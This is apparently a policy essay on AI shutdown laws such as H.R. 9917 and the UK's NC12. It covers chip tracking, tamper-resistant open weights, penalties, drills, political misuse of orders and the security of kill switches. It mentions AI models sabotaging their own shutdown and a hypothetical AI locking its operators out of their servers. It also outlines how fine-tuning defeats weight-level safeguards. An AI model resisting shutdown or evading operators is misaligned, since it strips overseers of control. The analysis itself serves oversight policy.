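The act may soon become law as part of the annual defence bill. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a report on Senator Jim Banks's website, described the plan in July. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported that Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the chip measures on December 3. The next day, Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reported that Scott's approval was the last one needed and that the text of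 the defence bill was expected within days. Congress had not yet voted on the bill.

#### Nvidia's objections

Nvidia, which makes most of the chips in question, has objected mainly over security and trust. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that building kill switches into chips would be a gift to hackers. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* points out that timing a chip's replies to verify its location requires neither a backdoor nor a kill switch. It reports that Nvidia treats tracking and backdoors as the same commercial problem, because foreign customers who distrust its chips may buy elsewhere.

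The claim that tracking may not work is weaker. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the act's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm his account. The Center for AI Safety, which supports the act, says prototypes already run on Nvidia's H100 chips. On November 30, as its chief executive prepared to testify to Congress, Nvidia announced expanded export control programmes (Dille, *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs*, 2026). Nvidia will require certain overseas cloud companies to verify where their chips are, according to IANS's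 *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026).

Reber's warning applies much more strongly to the CNAS licence than to location checks. If every advanced chip depended on the same authorisation system, a stolen key or a software fault could stop a large share of the world's AI computing at once. This would be a common-cause failure like the one at Salem, except that the fault would cause unwanted shutdowns.

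### Weights that resist changes or expire

Some researchers have tried to build the protection into the weights, so that every copy would have it. Early attempts trained a model to keep its safeguards even if somebody trained it further. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, retested two such methods and found that small changes to the attack could defeat them. Sometimes it was enough to change the random seed, which sets the order of the training examples.

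Leaving dangerous knowledge out of a model has worked better than adding safeguards after training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text about biological threats from the training data of models with 6.9 billion weights. They then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on up to 300 million tokens of such text. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with safeguards added after training, and showed no loss of unrelated abilities.

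However, the attack in that experiment took little computing power. By the usual rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight per token, so 300 million tokens would take about 1.2 × 10^19 operations, which a single H100 chip could do in less than a day. The experiment therefore shows that filtering makes an attack harder, but not that it would stop a determined group with a modest budget. Kimi K3 also has about 400 times as many weights, and a larger model may infer more of what its developer removed. O'Brien and colleagues also found that the filtered models could still use dangerous information if somebody supplied it, for example through a search tool.

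Another approach is to make tampering damage the model. Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Model*, trained models so that further training on harmful material would damage their general abilities. In their tests, heavy attacks left the models practically unusable. But an attacker who ruins one copy can start again from the original download with a different method, as many times as the budget allows.

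A file of weights cannot enforce its own expiry date, so something outside the file has to check the date. If the program that runs the model does this, the user can replace the program, just as router owners replaced their firmware. The developer could instead encrypt the weights and send temporary keys to secure chips. That could work on a customer's own hardware, but the customer could no longer inspect or freely modify the model, so it would not be an open-weight release in the usual sense.

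None of these methods would let anybody shut a model down. Filtering might make shutdown less necessary for one kind of danger, such as biological weapons, while leaving the model's other abilities intact. Dangerous programming skills are much harder to filter out, because finding security flaws takes the same knowledge as fixing them.

### Models released abroad

The best open-weight models are Chinese. An American rule on testing before release would do little to constrain Moonshot AI, which could publish Kimi K3's successor from Beijing without U.S. federal or California approval. If the rule led American companies to stop publishing open weights, users who wanted them could download Chinese ones.

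Duties on American sharing sites, cloud companies and data centres would apply to foreign models as well as domestic ones. A cloud company in Virginia can stop Kimi K3 as easily as it can stop an American model. H.R. 9917 would cover a large enough host of either kind of model, but officials would first have to establish that developing the model took more than $100 million of computing at American prices. For a Chinese model, they might have to estimate this without the developer's records. A rule based on what the model can do, or on a published list of models, would avoid this problem.

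An American shutdown duty would not stop copies in China or on a private server in a third country. A government could ask other countries for help, as British police did with stolen phones, but those countries may disagree about whether the model is dangerous, and some may depend on it.

### The dispute over open release

People who want to exempt open weights from shutdown duties argue that the duties would deter publication and leave AI in the hands of a few large companies. They also argue that open models let outsiders examine how a system works, an advantage the Assembly committee recognized, and that no one could meet a shutdown duty that covers downloaded copies. The last argument is sound, but it supports only the limit that California adopted. It doesn't justify exempting a company from testing a model before publishing it, or exempting a cloud company that serves the model.

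Bengio draws the opposite conclusion from the impossibility of recall, arguing that the time to act on much more capable models is before release. He has supported open source throughout his career, but he cites an open model that people used on a massive scale to generate child sexual abuse material. The developer's terms prohibited this, but the ban achieved nothing because "we can never go back".

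In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that governments can keep powerful AI from spreading and worry that trying would concentrate it in too few hands. They prefer resilience, or preparing society to withstand misuse. In the water-system example, this would mean fixing the utility's software, separating its pumps from the internet and training staff to run them by hand. These measures help whether the attacker uses an American model, a Chinese one or none at all. But they are expensive, and thousands of small utilities would have to carry them out.

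Much of the disagreement depends on what a new release adds to the models people can already download. If Kimi K3 can already help with a particular attack, withholding an American model of similar ability achieves little. If the new model would be the first open one with that ability, delaying its release gives utilities more time to fix their systems. Open models are only months behind the best hosted ones, so a government that relied on delay would have to act quickly.

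## Testing the AI proposals against the record

The older laws differ in whom they burdened, who could defeat the device and how anybody found out.

| Case | Who bore the burden | Who could defeat it | How the problem came to light | Who paid | What happened to the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seat-belt interlock | Every driver | Owners | Telephone surveys and roadside counts | Unbelted drivers and passengers, in injuries | Congress banned it after 14 months |
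| Factory machine guards | Workers | Workers, sometimes with the employer's approval | Questionnaires | Injured workers | Survived; designers now have to reduce the incentive |
| Emission limits for new cars | Manufacturers | Manufacturers | A university's road tests | Volkswagen, about $20 billion in the US | Survived; regulators added road tests |
| Ban on removing emission controls | Truck owners | Owners who bought a kit | Sellers' records | Kit sellers, and people who breathe the exhaust | Still law, but without criminal prosecutions over software since January 2026 |
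| Reactor trips | Plant owners | Nobody deliberately; wear and neglect | Two failures in real use | The owner, $850,000 | Tightened in 1984 |
| Blowout preventers | Rig owners and well operators | Nobody deliberately; faulty wiring | The Deepwater Horizon disaster | Eleven workers died; BP pleaded guilty | Tightened in 2016, then revised under each administration |
| Trading controls | Trading firms | Staff who overrode or ignored warnings | Runaway orders | Knight Capital, over $460 million; Citigroup, £61.7 million in fines | Survived |
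| Phone locks | Phone makers | Thieves | Stolen phones came back online abroad | Victims of theft | Survived |
| Router radio limits | Router makers and hobbyists | Owners who replaced the software | Interference with weather radar | TP-Link, $200,000 | The FCC narrowed its guidance |

In these cases, no firm revealed the problem through its own declaration. Knight's chief executive had signed a certificate less than five months before the firm's router went out of control. H.R. 9917, the AI Kill Switch Act, would not even require a certificate.

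The seat-belt interlock is a poor guide to how the public would react to an AI law, because a shutdown capability doesn't inconvenience customers until somebody uses it. A backlash is more likely to come after a mistaken shutdown, from businesses that lost a service they relied on.

Emission limits are a closer match for the AI proposals, because a few sophisticated manufacturers paid for a benefit that went mostly to other people. But the AI regulator would have an easier job than the EPA, which had to oversee millions of vehicles. Monique Bhargava, a technology lawyer interviewed for TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, expects few companies to reach the bill's revenue threshold of $500 million. If six did, inspectors could visit each one monthly with 72 visits a year.

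### What has to stop, and how fast

H.R. 9917, the US House of Representatives bill, sets no time limit for stopping a model. The phrase "as soon as practicable" applies only to preserving the weights, notifying users and confirming that the company has carried out the order. A government lawyer could argue that a company can't promptly confirm it has carried out an order unless it carries the order out promptly. The company's lawyer could reply that Congress attached the phrase to those three duties and not to stopping the model.

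The difference between minutes and days is large when software acts on its own. If 1,000 agents each take one action every five seconds, they take 120,000 actions in ten minutes and about 35 million in two days.

The Secretary of Homeland Security could fill this gap in the rule, or put a deadline in each order. A reasonable deadline is hard to determine. In June the Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes, according to *License to model* (2026), an analysis by the law firm HSF Kramer. Anthropic needed about three and a half hours after the formal letter, but some of that time probably went to legal argument. OpenAI's figure of 35 seconds covers its research jobs, not ChatGPT.

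Because the term "shut down" is undefined, a company and the Secretary could also disagree about whether the company has followed an order to shut down a model. Suppose the company does what Anthropic did in June, cutting off every customer but keeping the weights on its servers, and its own staff go on using the model for research. The company could say it has shut down the product, even though the model is still running. Europe's rule for trading firms avoids this dispute by specifying what has to stop, which is any or all unexecuted orders on any or all trading venues. An equivalent rule for AI would cover every running copy the company controls, including internal copies and training runs, and would require them to stay off until a named person restarts them.

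The bill's deadlines are also in the wrong order. The voluntary standards are due three months after the binding rule, so a company might build one system to satisfy the rule and then learn that the government recommends another. The European Union faced the same problem with its stop-button requirement, which it postponed because the technical standards weren't ready. Congress could swap the two deadlines. Even if it didn't, the damage would be limited because the Secretary must reissue the rule every year and could add the standards to the second version.

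#### Is it too early for technical detail?

Opponents say lawmakers are writing rules for a technology nobody understands well enough. NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies, objected that a California bill requiring a kill switch relied on "underdeveloped standards". The CyberScoop opinion article *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes* notes that the Commerce Department's testing body has not finished its security standards for AI agents. Bhargava, who is more sympathetic to the bill, also expects a shutdown capability to be costly and burdensome to build, partly because existing systems may lack it.

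The older laws support this objection when the detail concerns the mechanism. NHTSA prescribed the order in which a driver had to sit down and buckle up, and Congress then limited the seat-belt buzzer to eight seconds without any scientific basis. Both choices aged badly, while rules that specified a result lasted longer. The 1984 nuclear rule, which still applies, requires backup equipment that differs from the main trip system but leaves the design to the plant.

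A shutdown law could follow the nuclear example by setting the coverage and the time limit and leaving the engineering to the developer. If nobody knows the right time limit yet, the first year's rule could require companies to measure how long a full stop takes and report the result. The Secretary could then base the second year's limit on those figures. The measurements would cost the companies something, but the rule would not commit them to a particular design.

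Bill Gates made a more basic objection, that AI models can't yet seize computers and resist being shut down, and he argued that policymakers should require monitoring instead (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*). But a shutdown can fail even if the model doesn't resist. On September 20, OpenAI's monitoring worked but its automatic stop did not, so more monitoring alone would not have ended that run sooner.

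But better tracking would make a stop more complete, because a company can't stop a copy it has lost track of, as Knight found with its eighth server. The Stop Rogue AI Act, a bipartisan House bill from Mike Lawler and Josh Gottheimer, would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write standards for finding AI agents, identifying who built them and who operates them, and letting people grant or revoke the agents' access.

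Congress has not settled any of this. In September the Senate blocked Louisiana Republican John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act, which would have required developers to give humans a way to shut down their systems. If H.R. 9917 lapses in January, its sponsors could correct the drafting before they reintroduce it. Giella reports that Democrats will control both chambers. Before the election, President Trump threatened to veto their legislation, although AI is one of the few subjects on which the parties have worked together.

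### Checking before the emergency

H.R. 9917 requires an audit after a company confirms that it has obeyed an emergency order. The British amendment, NC12, would require regular exercises before any emergency. The failures at Salem and on the Deepwater Horizon are a strong argument for the British approach, because in both cases the equipment was faulty before anyone needed it.

Suppose that faults in a company's shutdown system arise at random, once every two years on average, and stay hidden until somebody tries to use it. This failure rate is invented, but the effect of testing is clear:

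| Testing | Chance that the system is broken when needed |
|---|---|
| Monthly, with immediate repair | About 2% |
| Yearly, with immediate repair | About 21% |
| None for three years | About 78% by the end |

These figures assume that each test finds every fault, which Salem's tests did not. They may also overstate the risk that an untested system would fail. A circuit breaker in a power station sits idle, but an AI company starts and stops servers every day and regularly replaces old models with new ones. This routine work tests some of the machinery a shutdown would use, but not the decision to stop everything at once or the list of where every copy is running.

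Fixed test schedules also suit software less well than machinery. The latches in Salem's breakers wore out over years, but an engineer can break a shutdown program in an afternoon with one update. ESMA advises European trading firms to consider a new test after any change to the kill switch. That approach fits AI better, though a law could require scheduled tests as well.

NC12's exercises have to check that the minister's order can arrive safely and that the data centre can carry it out. Company tests may leave out the first check, but an order can fail because the official has an old telephone number or because the night manager doesn't believe the caller. H.R. 9917 has no exercise that would find such a fault.

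Full drills that stopped a popular service for ten minutes every month would annoy millions of customers and could harm some of them. A regulator could instead choose one data centre or one product without notice, order a stop, and time it. Over a year the drills would cover most of the company's systems, and the company would not know which one came next. An inspector would still need an independent way, such as records of chip or electricity use, to find copies the company had left off its list.

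H.R. 9917's exclusion for structured testing presumably covers shutdown drills. If a model sabotaged its own shutdown during a drill, the company would not have to report it, even though such sabotage is first on the bill's list of incidents. The exclusion makes sense for emergency orders, because the government shouldn't shut down a product over a laboratory result. It makes much less sense for reporting. Congress could keep the exclusion for orders and require companies to report failed drills confidentially.

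The bill would also exempt nonpublic information that companies submit from federal, state and local freedom of information laws. Keeping the details of a shutdown system from attackers is a good reason for secrecy, but the bill makes no exception for results, so the public might never learn how many companies failed. Europe's trading rules have the same weakness. Publishing totals, such as the number of drills, the number of failures and the median stopping time, would reveal little to attackers.

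UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) would require the government to report to Parliament every six months on the causes of AI emergencies, including attacks by foreign states and systems that escape human oversight. The reports would not have to include the results of the exercises.

### What defiance would cost

The maximum penalty under H.R. 9917 for violating the emergency provisions is $20 million a day, or $7.3 billion a year. About 30 million subscribers paying $20 a month would bring in that much. If a model's annual revenue is higher, a day of full shutdown costs its owner more in gross revenue than a day's maximum penalty.

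The June order to Anthropic lasted 18 days. For an order of the same length under H.R. 9917, the comparison would look like this:

| Model's annual revenue | Revenue lost by obeying | Maximum penalty for defying |
|---|---|---|
| $500 million | $25 million | $360 million |
| $2 billion | $99 million | $360 million |
| $7.3 billion | $360 million | $360 million |
| $15 billion | $740 million | $360 million |

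The penalty therefore deters the smallest companies the bill covers and is weakest against the largest. The real break-even point could be higher or lower than $7.3 billion. A company saves on electricity and chip rental while its model is off, and if those savings came to 40% of revenue, the break-even point would rise to about $12.2 billion. Some customers would leave for a rival and not return, which would make shutting down more expensive and lower the break-even point. The Secretary may also impose less than the maximum penalty after weighing the company's good faith and past record. At half the maximum, the break-even point would fall to $3.65 billion.

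Open defiance is still unlikely. The Secretary can refer the case to the Attorney General, who can sue in federal district court even before a violation. A judge could order the company to comply, and executives who disobeyed would risk contempt. The company would also have to explain to customers, investors and its own staff why it was running a model the government considered dangerous. Anthropic obeyed the June order despite thinking it was mistaken, but that order came with a threat of criminal penalties, which H.R. 9917 lacks.

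A company is more likely to be tempted to delay. A model that earns $7.3 billion a year brings in about $830,000 an hour. If the order has no deadline, it is unclear when lateness becomes a violation, so the company could earn about $10 million while it spends half a day asking for clarification.

Congress could tie the penalty to revenue, as the EU's AI Act does. A maximum daily penalty of 1% of a model's annual revenue would be 3.65 times the model's average daily revenue, however much it earns, so large companies would have the same reason to obey as small ones.

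#### The ordinary penalty and the 30-day cure

A company that fails to maintain the shutdown capability faces a lower maximum penalty of $2 million a day, or $730 million for a breach lasting a year. That would be ruinous for a company that earns $500 million from its model, but less than 4% of revenue for one that earns $20 billion.

Even so, the amount looks large enough. Suppose a large developer could save $30 million a year by neglecting drills and standby staff. A one-in-24 chance each year of paying the full $730 million would cancel out the saving, and regular inspections could easily raise the chance above that.

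The cure clause could undo this. It excuses minor violations and, read literally, any technical defect, even a serious one, that the company corrects within 30 days of discovery. A company whose shutdown system had been broken for a year could repair it within 30 days of an inspector's visit and owe nothing. Its expected penalty for neglect would be close to zero, however high the daily maximum.

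A court might read the clause more narrowly. Judges often interpret a phrase in the light of its neighbours, so a technical defect listed next to a trivial violation may have to be trivial too. In legal usage, a "technical defect" can also mean a formal mistake, such as a missing signature. A company that never built a shutdown system would struggle to call its absence a defect. A system that exists but doesn't work is harder to classify, though it would probably be excused under the clause's plain wording.

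The clause could matter even more during an emergency. If a company's shutdown failed on the day of an order and its engineers fixed it on the thirtieth day, the company could try to avoid 29 days of penalties, worth up to $580 million. The bill also doesn't specify who has to discover the failure. If it has to be the company, the 30 days begin only when it finds the failure, so a company that never tests its shutdown can stay protected by the clause indefinitely.

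Some version of the clause may be worth keeping, because a company that risks a large fine for every fault it finds has a reason not to search for faults. The clause would do more good if it covered only faults that a company found in its own drills and promptly reported, and did not apply to emergency orders.

An administration that disliked the law could also stop enforcing it, as the Justice Department did with criminal cases over truck emission software. Requiring companies to publish a summary of an annual audit would at least make the neglect visible.

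### Who should hold the power

Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, asks who triggers a shutdown, what is shut off and when. SB 1047 would have left the decision to the developer, while H.R. 9917 and NC12 would let a minister make it too.

Only the developer can act in the first hours, because it sees the alerts and knows the system. H.R. 9917 gives it 15 days to report an incident, so the Secretary might not hear of an emergency until two weeks after it began. An emergency order could hardly have come in time to stop OpenAI's September run, which ended less than three hours after the first alert.

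But the developer also loses money by stopping a model. European trading rules deal with the same conflict by giving compliance staff access to the kill function, or to somebody who has it. An AI law could similarly require a developer to name people outside the product team who may stop a model without the chief executive's permission, though none of the AI texts does this.

A government order is useful when the company refuses, or when it can't see the harm its model is causing elsewhere. A supporter quoted in Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill* argued that the government must be able to shut down AI systems that threaten national security. Rozenshtein recounts that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also argued that governments should be able to block a dangerous model, in an essay published days before the June order. Amodei asked for outside assessment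 and protection against political favouritism.

#### Political misuse

The June order shows why he wanted that protection. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court. It had refused to let the military use its models for all lawful purposes, which, according to HSF Kramer, included fully automated killing and mass domestic surveillance. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar hacking abilities. This doesn't prove that officials acted from spite, since the Amazon report gave them a separate reason. But Anthropic couldn't test the government's motive, because the letter didn't include the evidence. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* asks whether the government now has a kill switch for American AI companies whenever anyone reports a vulnerability.

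H.R. 9917 would improve on the June process in some respects. It requires that an incident has occurred, that the response is proportionate, and that the Secretary consults the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. In June, S&P Global reported, no other agency had reviewed the order. But all three officials answer to the same president, and the bill defines an incident so loosely that almost any large developer will have had one. The bill also leaves the Commerce Department's export powers unchanged, so a government that found the new procedure inconvenient could send another letter like Lutnick's.

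One capability the bill requires could be misused. Companies must be able to suspend any account, user or pattern of use that the Secretary identifies as posing a risk of violating the law or the company's terms of service. The Secretary could order a suspension only after a covered incident, but terms of service forbid many things unrelated to catastrophe, and a company that has built the tool may find it hard to refuse an informal request to use it. Limiting the requirement to users connected with the incident would remove most of the danger.

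An order under H.R. 9917 also has no end date. A company can ask the Secretary to reconsider or petition a court, but the bill sets no conditions for restoring a model once the company has fixed the problem. The lack of agreed conditions also prolonged Anthropic's shutdown in June. NC12 is better on this point because it requires a review before a data centre resumes work, and it lets the High Court cancel measures officials take against an operator and award compensation. A good compromise would let the Secretary order an immediate stop that expires after, say, 72 hours unless a judge extends it. The government could then act within minutes but would need the agreement of someone outside the administration before the order did lasting damage.

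#### Stopping the wrong model

Even an honest official can be wrong to order a shutdown. CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, argued that the June shutdown hurt people who were using the models to defend computer networks. Switching off the defenders' best tool during an attack may help the attacker.

The harm from a mistake grows as other services come to depend on a model. Under the American bill, the Secretary must consider moving dependent operations to a backup or an earlier version, but doesn't have to move them. Notion's agents switched to an older Anthropic model in June, so this can work when the older model is good enough. A hospital or power company needs to know beforehand whether it is. The duty to test the fallback belongs partly with the customer, and Montana's first draft required yearly tests from firms that let AI control infrastructure. Bhargava reports that some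 companies already ask AI suppliers for kill-switch provisions in their contracts. They could also ask for a tested fallback.

A reactor trip is a misleading guide to how many false alarms an AI shutdown law should tolerate. When a reactor stops unnecessarily, other power stations usually make up the difference, so its designers can accept some false alarms to avoid missing a real emergency. An AI model that thousands of businesses use may have no equally capable substitute. The more those businesses depend on it, the stronger the evidence an official should need to order a full shutdown, and the more useful a partial shutdown becomes.

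### A switch that attackers could use

CyberScoop's article calls a mandatory kill switch a backdoor, a deliberate weakness that criminals and foreign governments will try to exploit. The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (July 2026) similarly warns of new dangers to critical infrastructure. Some supporters of shutdown technology share the concern. Researchers who proposed chips that need a renewable licence also warned that criminals could target the mechanism, according to a 2024 report on Slashdot.

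The history of wiretapping partly supports this objection. Many countries require telephone networks to support police wiretaps, so manufacturers build the function into their equipment. In 2004 and 2005, unknown attackers planted software in Ericsson exchanges on Vodafone's Greek network and used it to turn on this function, tapping about 100 mobile phones, including the prime minister's. Vodafone had not bought the program normally used to manage and log taps, so its staff had no record of them. The company found out only after the attackers' software interfered with text messages.

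In 2024, American officials disclosed that Salt Typhoon, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government, had broken into several American telecommunications companies. A 1994 law requires such companies to be able to carry out court-ordered wiretaps. The hackers copied many customers' call records and some of the information that law enforcement had requested under court orders. The public evidence does not establish that they got in through the wiretap systems.

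CyberScoop relies on an older example, the Clipper Chip. The National Security Agency developed this encryption chip in 1993 with a built-in way for the government to recover the key. In 1994 Matt Blaze of AT&T Bell Laboratories published a flaw that let users forge the data the government needed, so they could keep the encryption and lock the government out. The article wrongly describes this flaw as letting unauthorised parties exploit the backdoor. Clipper is therefore better evidence that users bypass controls than that outsiders break in through them.

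The wiretap cases also differ from H.R. 9917 in what an intruder gains. An intruder who controls a wiretap function can access private conversations, and the victim may never notice. If the intruder instead triggers a shutdown function, everybody notices that the service is off, and the company can turn it back on because the model's weights survive. CyberScoop concedes part of this when it distinguishes confidentiality from availability.

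The supporters' best reply is that H.R. 9917 leaves the company in control of the shutdown mechanism. The government would send an order, and the company's staff would carry it out. Officials would get no password or connection to the servers. A company that runs a hosted model must already be able to turn it off to install updates or replace old versions. For such a company, the law would mostly require preparation for a shutdown it can already carry out.

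That reply only partly answers the objection. A central system that can stop every copy within seconds is a more attractive target than a hundred separate controls. An attacker who took it over could cause an outage at the worst moment, for example just before attacking networks that the model helps defend. A forged order could have the same effect without any break-in. NC12's secure channel would make forgery harder, but the channel would also need protection.

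Ordinary precautions would reduce these risks. A company could require two people to approve a full stop, call the department back on a known number before acting on an order, and keep a log that the people using the switch cannot alter. Vodafone lacked such a log in Greece. The company should also rehearse the restart, since an attacker gains much less from a ten-minute outage. Requiring two approvals slows a real shutdown slightly, so two approvers have to be on duty at all hours.

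CyberScoop's other security argument is that foreign governments will avoid American AI if Washington can switch it off. This concern is more about trust than hacking, and the June order had already raised it without any new law. A statute involving a judge and an expiry date might reassure those governments more than the present arrangement does.

The Washington Examiner article describes a hypothetical AI that attacks the electricity grid after changing the passwords on its own servers to lock its operators out. The article suggests that a switch that depended on those passwords would fail. The nuclear regulators addressed this kind of problem by requiring a second system that shared as little as possible with the first. For a hosted model, a cloud operator or a separate team could provide this backup by cutting the power or the network without logging in to the affected servers. H.R. 9917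 requires only "a technical capability", so a company could comply with a single switch that its own model was able to disable.
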